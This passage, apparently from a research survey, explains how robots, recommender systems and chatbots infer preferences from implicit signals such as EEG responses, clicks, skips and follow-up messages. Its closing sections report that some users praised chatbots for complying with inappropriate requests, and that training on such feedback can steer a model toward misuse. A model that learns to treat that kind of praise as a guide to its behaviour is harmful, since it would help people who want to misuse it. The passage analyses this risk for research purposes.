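The network was right 70% to 90% of the time for most of the 12 people whose EEG was used, though for some it was barely better than chance. Even the higher accuracies leave many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose the network is right 80% of the time and the robot makes mistakes in 10 of 100 actions. The network flags 8 of the mistakes but also 18 of the 90 correct actions, so only 31% of its alarms are real.

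A robot can still learn from such a signal, because over many attempts bad actions receive low rewards more often than good ones. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. It never succeeded with only the task rewards and collision penalties, and it succeeded in 54% with an additional hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path. Each robot trained for 150,000 time steps, which gave random mistakes plenty of time to average out. Repetition wouldn't correct a consistent misreading, such as one that occurs because a person always reacts to fast but safe movements.

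Kim and colleagues replayed EEG from an earlier experiment in which people had watched a different robot make mistakes, so nobody was watching this arm. Their result shows that a robot can learn despite imperfect decoding, but not that people would react to this arm's errors in the same way. A person at home might also produce the response for a reason unrelated to the robot, such as noticing that they had left the stove on.

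Researchers are trying other brain signals and more adaptable decoders. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses changes in the brain's blood flow instead of electrical activity, and learns from a limited set of recordings. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) explores how to train decoders to cope with the variable timing and sensory conditions a robot would meet outside the laboratory.

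### Consent to unintended feedback

Kim and colleagues present it as an advantage that brain responses are involuntary, since the person doesn't have to interrupt what they are doing. But the person also can't choose which reactions to share, and can only stop sharing them by taking off the cap.

Cui and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, then infer their beliefs or make the messages more persuasive. They also warn that the method may work less well for groups who are poorly represented in the training data. People who know that a system adapts to their faces may also start making faces on purpose, in which case the robot could no longer treat a grimace as a sincere reaction.

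This complicates research, because telling people exactly how a system will use their reactions may change those reactions. Cui and colleagues obtained consent to record but fully explained the purpose only afterwards. Stiber and colleagues marked the recording area with tape and signs, asked for consent on the ordering screen, and kept recordings only of people who had agreed. That works for a coffee stand in a hallway, but a household robot would also observe guests and children who have not consented.

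### The intact vase

People also leave evidence in their surroundings. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) describe Alice, who asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot sees that the vase is intact even though Alice has been moving around the room, and infers that she has been taking care not to break it.

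Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase would break it on 50% of their trips across the room, while someone who does care would break it on 1%. If the robot initially assigns a 50% chance that Alice cares, an intact vase after one trip raises that to 66%. After ten trips it rises to 99.9%, even though Alice was only walking to the door.

The general method has to consider everything Alice might have done:

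P(current state | θ) = sum over possible pasts of P(past | θ)

Here θ is the list of weights in her objective, and the sum covers only pasts that end in the current state. The robot starts with a guess at θ and works out how to change it to make each possible past more likely. It then averages these changes, counting the more likely pasts more heavily, and repeats. Finally, it adds the resulting objective to the one Alice specified.

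In small simulated rooms, the robot using Shah and colleagues' method avoided the vase and also discovered tasks nobody had given it. When it found apples in a basket near some trees, it started harvesting apples. In another room with a moving toy train, it left the train alone, while a robot using a simpler method that penalized every change to the scene immediately broke the train to keep it in place.

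The robot also learned some things that weren't true. In one room, a battery was missing and the train was running. The robot correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but it also wrongly inferred that she disliked having batteries around, because the state of the room fitted both explanations. In the vase room, it gave carpets a slightly positive weight because the way to Alice's door usually crosses them. A robot makes the same mistake when it learns from a clumsy push that someone likes a tilted cup.

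The method also failed when the vase stood far from Alice's route and the robot knew exactly where she had started. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot gave it almost no weight and broke it on the way to the door. If the robot is unsure of her starting point, it also considers routes on which she could have broken the vase.

All of this assumes that the robot knows how the room changes over time and has a hand-written list of the features that matter. Shah and colleagues point out that if the robot doesn't know how the room changes, it can't easily tell what people caused from what happened by itself. Their model also doesn't account for effort, so if Alice was too tired to wash up, the robot might conclude that she doesn't mind dirty dishes.

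### What else could the person have done?

An intact vase is evidence because Alice could have walked through it. The formula that Jeon and colleagues apply to pushes and off switches also compares what someone did with what they could have done instead. Their framework, reward-rational implicit choice, applies even if the person never consciously considered the other options. For each kind of behavior, it needs a list of options and a rule for what each option stands for.

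| Behavior | Options in the model | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the better of two paths | Either path | That path |
| Pushing the arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent by the push |
| Switching the robot off | Switch it off or do nothing | Stop where it is, or carry on |
| Leaving a room in some state | Every possible state of the room | The pasts that could have led to it |

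The person doesn't have to be trying to teach in any of these cases. Someone who hits the off switch in a panic may only want to prevent a disaster. The robot can still infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do, and avoid the same plan next time.

But the conclusion depends on which options the robot assumes the person had. Suppose someone pushes down on the arm of a robot holding a cup. The robot considers two explanations, that the person wants the cup lower or that they want it further from a laptop on the right. It assumes they could have pushed left, pushed down or done nothing. If they want the cup lower, pushing down is worth 1 and the other options are worth 0. If they want the cup further from the laptop, pushing left is worth 1, pushing down is worth 0.4 because it helps a little, and doing nothing is worth 0.

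If β is 5 and the robot starts by treating the explanations as equally likely, it ends up assigning a 95% probability to the person wanting the cup lower. This is because it would expect someone who cared about the laptop to push left.

If a wall blocks the arm from moving left, the person can only push down or do nothing. Someone who cared about the laptop would then very likely push down too, so the probability that the person wants the cup lower is only 53%. The push is the same and the person is equally rational in both cases. The robot's mistake was to infer that the person had chosen not to push left, when the wall made that impossible.

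A robot can make the same mistake with silence. Someone in the next room hasn't chosen to leave the robot alone. A robot that can see where people are and what they can reach could rule out the impossible options before it learns anything. This would be harder with options a person didn't think of, such as a button they don't know about.

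## How do recommender systems separate preferences from other reasons for clicking?

Recommender systems learn mainly from implicit feedback, which is evidence of preferences from ordinary behavior such as clicks, purchases and viewing time. Ratings would be clearer evidence, but they are scarce. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* that many people give no further feedback after watching a film or buying a product.

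People usually click on an item because they want to see it, not to teach the system anything, so most clicks are cues in the sense used earlier. The recommender has to estimate how reliably each click indicates a preference, often from a log that records little more than the person, the item and the time.

### What a click can mean

| Why the person clicked | Would they want more of the same? |
|---|---|
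| They like this kind of thing | Yes |
| Curiosity | Perhaps not after the first look |
| A misleading title | They want what the title promised |
| A prominent position on the page | Possibly, but they may never have looked further down |
| A slip of the finger | The click doesn't help to answer this |
| A gift | Not for themselves |
| Someone else was using the account | The other person might |

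Users notice when a recommender mistakes curiosity for preference. *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) reports interviews with 15 users, one of whom had searched for adult products out of curiosity and then kept seeing them recommended. Another watched horror during the day but found it awful to be shown horror at night, so a click may reflect a real preference that applies only in some situations. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes herd behavior as another reason for clicking, since people also click on things because others have.

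Of these kinds of clicks, only the accidental one resembles someone bumping into a robot. The others are deliberate, so even a perfect detector of accidental clicks would leave most of the problem unsolved. Wang and colleagues cite a study of online news in which more than half of the clicks did not reflect readers' preferences.

A missing click is ambiguous too, because the person may dislike the item, may not have seen it, or may already own it. Training a recommender still requires examples of what people don't want, so developers often pick unclicked items at random and treat them as rejections. Wang and colleagues train with one such item for every click. Most of these guesses are probably right, because most people don't want most items, but the person would have wanted some of them.

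### Confidence, position and viewing time

An influential early treatment came from Yifan Hu, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky in 2008. They worked with records of television viewing, and kept the system's guess about a preference separate from its confidence in that guess. The preference p is 1 if the person has watched a show and 0 if they haven't. The confidence c grows with r, the amount they have watched:

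c = 1 + αr

The system then chooses its predictions to minimize the sum of

c × (p − prediction)²

over all people and shows, plus a penalty that keeps the model simple. With α set to 40, one full viewing has a confidence of 41, three viewings have 121, and an unwatched show has 1. The system therefore treats an unwatched show as weak evidence of dislike, which it can easily overrule.

Hu and colleagues also noticed that people leave the television on. If someone stayed on one channel for several shows, they gave the later shows less weight, with the third counting for half. This handles one kind of incidental viewing, but only because the researchers had thought of it. The method generally assigns more confidence to repeated viewing, even though repetition doesn't always indicate interest, as the wrong entries in Meta's lists showed.

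The second treatment concerns position. In 2005, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues tracked people's eyes while they used Google. People looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first much more. They still tended to favor the top result when the researchers had secretly swapped the two, so a click partly reflects trust in the ranking. People also looked at lower results far less often, and nobody clicks on a result they haven't seen. A simple model captures this second effect:

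P(click) = P(the person looks at that position) × P(the item appeals to them)

Suppose a site shows two articles 1,000 times each. The first is at the top, where 90% of visitors look, and gets 90 clicks. The second is further down, where 20% look, and gets 30 clicks. About 900 people see the first article and 200 see the second, so the second appeals to a larger share of the people who see it, 15% compared with 10%.

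In training, a system can correct for position by dividing each click by the probability that the person looked at that position. For example, a click at the top might count as 1.1 clicks and one further down as 5. This removes the advantage of position on average, but it also counts an accidental click at the lower position as five. The designers must also estimate how often people look at each position, for instance by shuffling the results for some visitors.

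The third treatment uses viewing time as evidence of what happened after the click. A reader who leaves an article within a few seconds probably didn't get what they wanted, and researchers often use ten seconds as the cutoff. This catches many accidental clicks and misleading titles. However, someone can read a football score in five seconds and be satisfied, while an article left open during a phone call can be mistaken for one that held the reader's interest. For a purchase, there may be no viewing time to measure.

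### Dropping the clicks that don't fit

Wang and colleagues wanted a method that needs only the clicks. They first measured how much unwanted clicks hurt recommendations by training the same recommender twice, once on all interactions and once without those that people had apparently regretted. They compared the two on recall, the share of the items a person went on to like that the system put in its top 20 suggestions. Including the apparently regretted interactions lowered recall by 24% on a news dataset and by 10% on a dataset of book purchases.

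They then looked at how the recommender learns. For each click, it predicts a probability that the person would click, and its error is the loss:

loss = −ln(predicted probability)

Early in training, the regretted interactions had clearly higher losses than the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because regretted interactions involve items the person dislikes, which resemble the items the person never touched. Later in training the difference disappeared, because a large neural network eventually memorizes all its data, including the mistakes. A system can therefore use the loss to identify bad clicks only before the network has memorized them.

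Suppose someone has clicked on three items, and the recommender gave those clicks probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 2.30. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of using these numbers:

- The truncated loss drops the clicks with the highest losses. It drops none at first, then a steadily rising share up to a fixed maximum.
- The reweighted loss keeps every click but multiplies its loss by the predicted probability raised to a small power. With a power of 0.25, the three clicks keep 97%, 88% and 56% of their weight.

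The first method would discard the third click before the others. That click may have been a slip, or the person may have been choosing their first jazz record after years of buying metal. The recommender gives both a low probability because neither resembles anything the person has done before. The robot that learned less from pushes it couldn't explain had the same difficulty telling a stumble from a correction about an unknown laptop.

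To test the methods, the team needed to know which interactions were false positives, meaning that the person clicked or bought but didn't like the item. They identified these from ratings or reading times, which they hid from the recommender during training.

| Dataset | Type of interaction | Counted as a false positive if | Share of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa (news) | 419,491 clicks | The reader left within 10 seconds | 59% |
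| Amazon books | 2.7 million purchases | The buyer rated it below 3 out of 5 | 7% |
| Yelp (restaurants and bars) | 1.7 million reviewed visits | The visitor rated it below 3 out of 5 | 16% |

The test data contained only interactions that people hadn't regretted. The two methods improved three recommenders by 2.5% to 14.4% on average across the datasets and measures. Dropping clicks usually worked better than reducing their weight. The best results came from dropping at most 10% to 30% of the data, and performance fell sharply above 40%.

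The method assumes that false positives are a minority, which isn't true of Adressa by the team's definition. With two of the three recommenders, the gains were smallest on Adressa.

On the Amazon data, the truncated loss eventually discarded nearly half of the false positives, which were purchases the buyer regretted. But only about 10% of what it discarded was a false positive, about twice the share that random discarding would give. The rest were purchases the buyer had rated 3 or higher. Recommendations improved anyway, with recall in the top 50 rising from 0.061 to 0.071.

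Wang and colleagues conclude that pruning is worth the loss of many good examples. That's fair if the aim is a better average score. But the method is wrong about individual clicks nine times out of ten, so its success can hardly all come from recognizing mistakes. Some of the gain may come from dropping unusual clicks of every kind, which would let the recommender fit common tastes more closely.

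*Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (2021) added the few ratings that people do leave, either before or after the loss-based training. This improved the results further, which is unsurprising because ratings contain information about satisfaction that clicks don't.

### What a low rating means

The definition of a false positive combines several things that the earlier table separates. Someone who buys a crime novel and gives it two stars meant to buy it, was disappointed by it, and probably still likes crime novels. Someone who buys a gift may give it five stars because the recipient was delighted, and the test then counts the purchase as the buyer's true preference. People who click on something by accident seldom review it, so the Amazon and Yelp data probably contain hardly any slips.

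The cutoff also varies. *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias* (Zeng, Lu and Zhang, 2026) follows earlier work in treating every rating below 5 in the film dataset MovieLens as a false positive, so a four-star rating counts as noise.

These tests therefore measure whether a system can predict satisfaction, which is useful to a shop. They give little evidence about whether it can tell accidental clicks from intended ones.

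### When the click is unusual but genuine

Much of the recent work deals with clicks like the one on the jazz record, which reflect a real preference but are hard for the recommender to predict. Researchers call these hard examples. Zeng and colleagues point out that the probability that a click is genuine can't be worked out from clicks alone, so every method relies on some assumption about what genuine clicks look like.

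Methods that drop high-loss clicks can remove genuine clicks on rare items. Few people have clicked on an obscure record, so the recommender has little data on it and predicts a low probability that even its fans will click on it. In one training run on Yelp data, genuine clicks on rare items had higher losses early in training than false positives did.

This also shifts the recommendations toward whatever is already popular. Suppose a system has 80 clicks on popular items, each with a predicted probability of 0.8, and 20 on rare items, each with 0.3. Weighting each click by its probability to the power of 0.2 gives weights of 0.96 and 0.79, which raises the popular items' influence from four times that of the rare items to almost five times.

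Zeng and colleagues' remedy is to trust the denoising less for rare items:

new weight = (1 − s) + s × old weight

where s is the square root of the item's popularity divided by that of the most popular item. Take the click with a probability of 0.1, which has an old weight of 0.63. If it was on the most popular item, s is 1 and the weight stays at 0.63. If the item is only a hundredth as popular, s is 0.1 and the weight rises to 0.96. The reasoning is that popular items appear everywhere and attract careless clicks, whereas people usually have to go looking for an obscure one. This seems right for a record shop. It would be less reliable on a site where strangers can upload obscure videos with misleading titles.

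The table shows the top-50 recall of three recommenders on Yelp. GMF and NeuMF learn a profile for each person and item, while LightGCN also passes information through the network of people who chose the same things.

| Recommender | No denoising | Dropping high-loss clicks | Adjusting for popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| NeuMF | 0.073 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| LightGCN | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.114 |

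The popularity adjustment did best with the first two recommenders. But LightGCN with no denoising had the highest score in the table, and on the Amazon data it also matched or beat every denoising method. Zeng and colleagues suggest that LightGCN already smooths out odd clicks by averaging over many connected people. They ran no repeated trials to test whether small differences were due to chance.

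Song, Chao and Liu (2025), in *Hard vs. Noise*, got a different result with the same recommender. In their experiments on Yelp, dropping high-loss clicks raised LightGCN's recall in the top 10 from 0.062 to 0.074. The two teams prepared their data and trained their models differently, so their scores aren't comparable. But the teams also reached different conclusions about whether the method helps, so a company would have to test it on its own data.

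Song and colleagues use a language model to supply information missing from the log. They first select the clicks that an ordinary recommender scores as least likely. GPT-4o then rates each one twice, once by comparing the item with a written profile of the person and once by comparing it with other items the person has chosen. A click counts as hard to predict but genuine only if both ratings are high. For example, the log might contain no link between headphones and guitars, but a language model can infer that someone who bought headphones enjoys music and might want to play it.

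The same model helps with missing clicks. To choose an example of something the person doesn't want, the recommender takes several unclicked items that it predicted they would like and picks the one whose description is least similar to their profile. This makes it less likely to count an item as rejected when the person would have liked it but didn't notice it.

On data from Amazon, Yelp and the games platform Steam, the method improved LightGCN by an average of 45%. It beat the best competing method, which also uses a language model, by only about 1% in top-10 recall, so most of the improvement seems to come from adding a language model rather than from this way of identifying hard examples. Each round of training also took five to seven times as long as normal, not counting the language model's ratings. Because language models sometimes invent connections, the team also had to add a step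 to make the recommender less dependent on any single connection.

A more basic limitation is that the profile describes what the person liked before. General knowledge can identify tastes that are new to the system but typical of similar people, such as a guitar for someone who owns headphones. It is much less useful when a person's interests really change. If a metal fan takes up gardening, nothing in their profile suggests plants, so the model would probably rate their first pair of secateurs as irrelevant, and the system would count it as noise.

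*ANCHOR* argues that denoising methods struggle because nobody has reliable labels for which clicks are noise. It therefore simulates users with AI agents, has them produce noisy clicks, and trains a detector on the result. The labels are correct by construction, but only for simulated users, a weakness that staged collisions shared. If real people misclick for reasons the simulation leaves out, the detector will learn the wrong signs.

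Choosing which data to keep matters more when a system discards more of it. *Efficient Content-based Recommendation Model Training via Noise-aware Coreset Selection* (2026) describes a method that saves computing time by training on only a small selection of the interactions. A person may have only a handful of clicks that reflect an unusual interest, and if the method discards them all, the system can't learn about that interest.

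### Deliberate clicks that people don't endorse

These methods are all designed to infer what a person wanted when they clicked. But people also click on things they want at that moment but wish they didn't want. Someone who opens an app for one video and keeps watching for an hour may regret it, even though they chose each video on purpose.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modeled this in 2022 by giving each user two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one deliberate. A simplified version shows the effect on the data. Suppose a person wants to watch one video and then stop. After each video, impulse carries them on to the next with probability q, and otherwise their deliberate side closes the app. On average they watch

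1 / (1 − q)

videos. If q is 0.5 they watch two, and if q is 0.9 they watch ten. The person wanted one video in both cases, but the log from the second looks like five times as much enthusiasm. A platform that tries to maximize viewing will then choose whatever raises q.

Denoising doesn't help here and may make things worse. Impulsive viewing is frequent and easy to predict, so it has a low loss and keeps its full weight. The occasional documentary that the person is glad to have watched is harder to predict, so denoising is more likely to drop it.

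*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) looked for this difference on Twitter (now X), which ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as likes and replies. The researchers compared the posts this algorithm chose for users with the ones they would have seen in reverse-chronological order, and asked the users about them. They preregistered their analysis, which limits how much they could pick out convenient results.

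The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Although the algorithm was built to predict engagement, users did not prefer the political posts it selected to those selected by a ranking that ignores preferences. This suggests that engagement with political posts is not a reliable sign of preference.

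Stated preferences may also be an imperfect guide to what people value. Milli and colleagues examined a ranking based on what users said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may have favored posts that agreed with the reader's views. On reflection, some people who say they want only posts they agree with might endorse that choice no more than they endorse their angry replies.

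### Clicks meant to train the system

Some clicks are corrections. People know that a recommender is learning from them, and they adjust their behavior to influence what it shows them.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657. Everyone listened to songs for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. Songs were chosen at random in both sessions, so any difference in behavior had to come from what people had been told.

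Before the second session, one group heard that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group received no such information. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs and the second 6.4, although both heard songs from the same collection.

A second comparison makes it less likely that participants were simply doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Half of them had heard at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the others only that the study was about general musical taste. Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each song, although nobody had told them that skipping mattered. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the system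 faster.

The team also asked people whether they do this on real platforms. About 47% of the answers described it clearly, 28% described nothing of the kind, and the rest were ambiguous. These percentages are rough, because ChatGPT sorted the answers, and its results varied a good deal between ten attempts. The answers themselves are more informative:

- One person gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated, because they love the band and wanted more punk.
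- Another avoids liking a song if they don't want a feed full of that artist.
- Some open links from friends in a second account, or use private browsing for things they only want to check.
- One likes things they dislike, and leaves the room while videos play, to keep YouTube from pigeonholing them.

In the first case, a system that takes the thumbs-up literally will learn that the person enjoys the song, when the person was only using it to change the genre. As with the clumsy push that tilted the cup, the person intended only one effect of the act. In the second case, the person enjoyed the song but deliberately withheld a like as a signal, and the system learns nothing from the song.

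Loss-based denoising is a particular risk for people who click on things to steer their recommendations. Someone who wants to move their feed toward punk has to click on things that don't match their history, and those clicks have the highest losses. A system that drops them would discard the correction and keep learning from the habits the person wanted to leave behind. The denoising experiments don't show how often this happens, because they used ratings and reading time to label interactions, which don't reveal whether someone was trying to steer the system.

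Strategic clicks can also mislead the company. Cen and colleagues describe a platform that tests a new algorithm and finds that likes go up. Users may like the new suggestions less and be pressing the button more often to change them, so the company could wrongly conclude that they prefer the new algorithm.

### Do the "not interested" buttons work?

Most platforms offer a more direct way to object, such as a "Not interested" button. This should be the easiest kind of correction to interpret because its meaning is explicit, but few people use it much. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analyzed data from 27,000 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform where people can ask not to see a video again or report it. Half of the users watched more than 4,600 videos during the collection period, but only about 29% of all users gave any negative feedback. The other 71% may still have disliked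 some of what they saw.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, tested YouTube's feedback controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). More than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. The button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback for each group of volunteers, and sent nothing for the control group. Mozilla then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

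| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with sending nothing |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube replied that the study didn't take account of how its systems work. It said the controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. That objection is reasonable, because someone who rejects one video about a war may be tired of that video, that channel or the whole subject, and Mozilla counted any similar video as a failure. But "Don't recommend channel" is a precise request, and even that prevented less than half of the unwanted recommendations.

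Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran a more controlled test on TikTok using automated accounts in the mobile app. They trained an account to show interest in a topic, then copied its viewing history to several new accounts. Because the copies started from the same point, the team could make each one behave differently and compare the next 200 videos.

In the first test the topic was cooking:

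| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos as a share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure wasn't significantly different from the figure for an account with no history. The accounts that used the button watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so the explicit correction outweighed the viewing. It also took few presses, since 4.75% of 200 videos is fewer than ten.

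The team then repeated the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button reduced recommendations about the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs, and the other five showed no clear difference.

This is a much better result for the button than Mozilla's. The platforms, years and measures differ, and Kaplan and colleagues' accounts also behaved unusually consistently. They rejected every video on the topic that their classifier recognized and showed no interest in anything else. A person might reject two cooking videos, watch a third because it looks delicious, and conclude that the button doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues say their findings don't contradict users who saw no effect, since a statistically clear change can still be smaller than people expect. The Xiaohongshu and Douyin users who had to repeat "Not interested" several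 times may have had the same problem.

The button is also hard to find. To find it on TikTok, people have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video. TikTok says the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app", which in practice means letting it learn from what people watch.

Finally, Kaplan and colleagues tested how long a correction lasts. After 200 videos of rejecting or skipping a topic, some accounts began watching it again, while others kept rejecting or skipping it. The team counted a relapse if the accounts that resumed watching received significantly more of the topic than the others.

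| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

An explicit rejection therefore lasted better than a series of skips, but new viewing could still override it. For cooking, that may be what the person wants, because people change their minds and a system that made every rejection permanent would be irritating. Sports betting is harder, because someone who has asked not to see it, perhaps to help them stop gambling, may still watch a betting video when one appears. Their viewing then conflicts with their earlier request, though both are deliberate.

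## How do language models and voice assistants decide what counts as feedback or an instruction?

When someone tells a chatbot "No, shorter than that", they mean to change one reply. The company that runs the chatbot may also use the message to train its next model, and the person may not know this.

Words are easier to interpret than a push or a click, because people can use them to explain what they want. But a chatbot still has to determine whether a message is a comment on its last reply, and whether a request applies only once. A voice assistant also has to determine whether the speech was directed at it.

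### Finding feedback in chat logs

People rarely rate a chatbot's replies, but they often react to them in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such reactions in two public collections of conversations. People in WildChat used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, while those in LMSYS were comparing models on a testing site. The researchers sorted the reactions into five types:

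- praise
- rephrasing the original request
- pointing out that the reply is wrong
- pointing out that it is wrong and explaining how to fix it
- asking for something the reply left out

In the longer conversations from a hand-labeled set of 109, more than half of people's later messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise.

The labels are uncertain, because someone who rephrases a question may be unhappy with the answer or may have realized the question was vague. Two of the researchers labeled the same conversations, and their agreement on whether a message contained feedback was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used to label messages automatically, found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

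Praise can be misleading too. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues read some of them and found people praising the model for not refusing inappropriate requests, and LMSYS users encouraging it to carry out harmful tasks. This praise is deliberate feedback, but a model that learned from it would become easier to misuse.

Someone who abandons a chat may have found what they needed or given up, and there is no next message to show which. If they continue, *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) proposes treating this as weak approval, unless they complain or have to repeat a preference. The paper also gives less weight to a message that changes the subject, since it's unclear whether the person liked the previous reply.

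Copying a reply is another possible sign of approval, but people copy some kinds of reply much more than others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, handle this much as recommenders handle an item's position on the page:

P(copy) = P(the person likes the reply) × P(the person copies this kind of reply if they like it)

Suppose people like 60% of replies. If they copy 80% of the factual answers they like, the chance that they liked an uncopied one is only 23%. If they copy just 5% of the casual replies they like, that chance is 59%, so not copying a casual reply is hardly evidence that they disliked it.

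Wang and colleagues tested their method on replies that already had ratings, and simulated which ones people would copy. They assumed that people copy only replies they like, but someone might copy a wrong answer to show a colleague the mistake.

### Does the content of a complaint help?

A complaint often explains what was wrong, so it should be more useful for training than a thumbs-down. Liu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the models in the logs, write new answers to requests that had led to complaints. It wrote some answers using both the request and the complaint, and others using the request alone. The team then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 answers of each kind.

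GPT-4 scored the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people for testing, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. The table shows the results for models trained on WildChat conversations, and higher scores are better.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
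| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered again | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints, answered without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answered with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench, but on WildBench it was worse than ignoring the complaint, and Vicuna ended up below where it started. With LMSYS conversations, using the complaint helped Vicuna but not Mistral on MT-Bench, and again hurt both models on WildBench.

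Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the person wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) illustrate how this could happen with someone who asks for a pasta recipe, then says it should be vegan. A model trained to give the vegan recipe straight away would be wrong for most people who ask for pasta.

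A language model judged that 47.9% of the complaints would apply to anyone asking the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its judgments in a sample. About half of the complaints were therefore corrections for one person, and using them to train a model for everyone would be reading too much into them.

However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the real problem is how researchers measure the benefit. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command meant to delete only inactive users, so it would delete every user. Two models then tried to repair the answers, with and without a message explaining the error. The team also ran this test with 1,000 real complaints.

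| Problems fixed | Without the feedback | With the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Telling the model only that something was wrong still helped a little. For cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the problem only when given the feedback, the team asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answer was better. It chose the repaired answer in 55% of the planted cases but only 34% of the real ones. The unrepaired answers tended to have more changes in style, which seem to have influenced its choices toward them.

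The results for planted errors are strong evidence that feedback helps, because the researchers knew what was wrong. The results for real complaints are weaker evidence, partly because the automatic verdicts on whether an answer had addressed the complaint agreed poorly with a person's judgment (0.24 on the same scale as before). An answer can also address a complaint without improving if the complaint was mistaken.

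The experiments also involved no training, so they don't directly contradict Liu and colleagues. A biased judge could explain some of the poor WildBench scores, especially since Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models judge badly on problems they can't solve. But the same GPT-4 judge gave higher scores on MT-Bench, so bias probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Training on whatever the person types next

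Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid sorting messages into types. After a person responds, their method calculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its reply if it had known what the person would type next. For each word (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word), the training signal is

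signal = ln [ P(word, knowing the next message) / P(word, not knowing it) ]

Suppose someone asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of one of the extra words from 0.4 to 0.05, the signal for that word is −2.1, and training makes the word less likely. If the complaint raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9, the signal is +0.6. An unrelated message such as "What is 27 × 4?" hardly changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it, even without a separate detector for incidental messages.

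The team trained several small models on 14,000 conversations already filtered for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all five benchmarks. For example, its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, rose from 83.9 to 85.0. When it was trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, the gains were smaller and its score on difficult math and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

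A message can be relevant to a reply without being a complaint about it. In one of the team's examples, someone asks for a more formal version of an email, and the signal becomes strongly negative for words such as "Hey" and "Quick". The team expects the model to write more formal work emails from then on. That helps if the first draft was too casual. But the person might want a friendly email for a teammate and a formal one for a client, in which case the model has been trained against a draft that was fine. Like the robot that learned to tilt a cup, the model can learn a general lesson that the person never intended.

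Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to make the model behave badly. It would learn from someone praising a harmful answer just as it would from someone fixing a bug.

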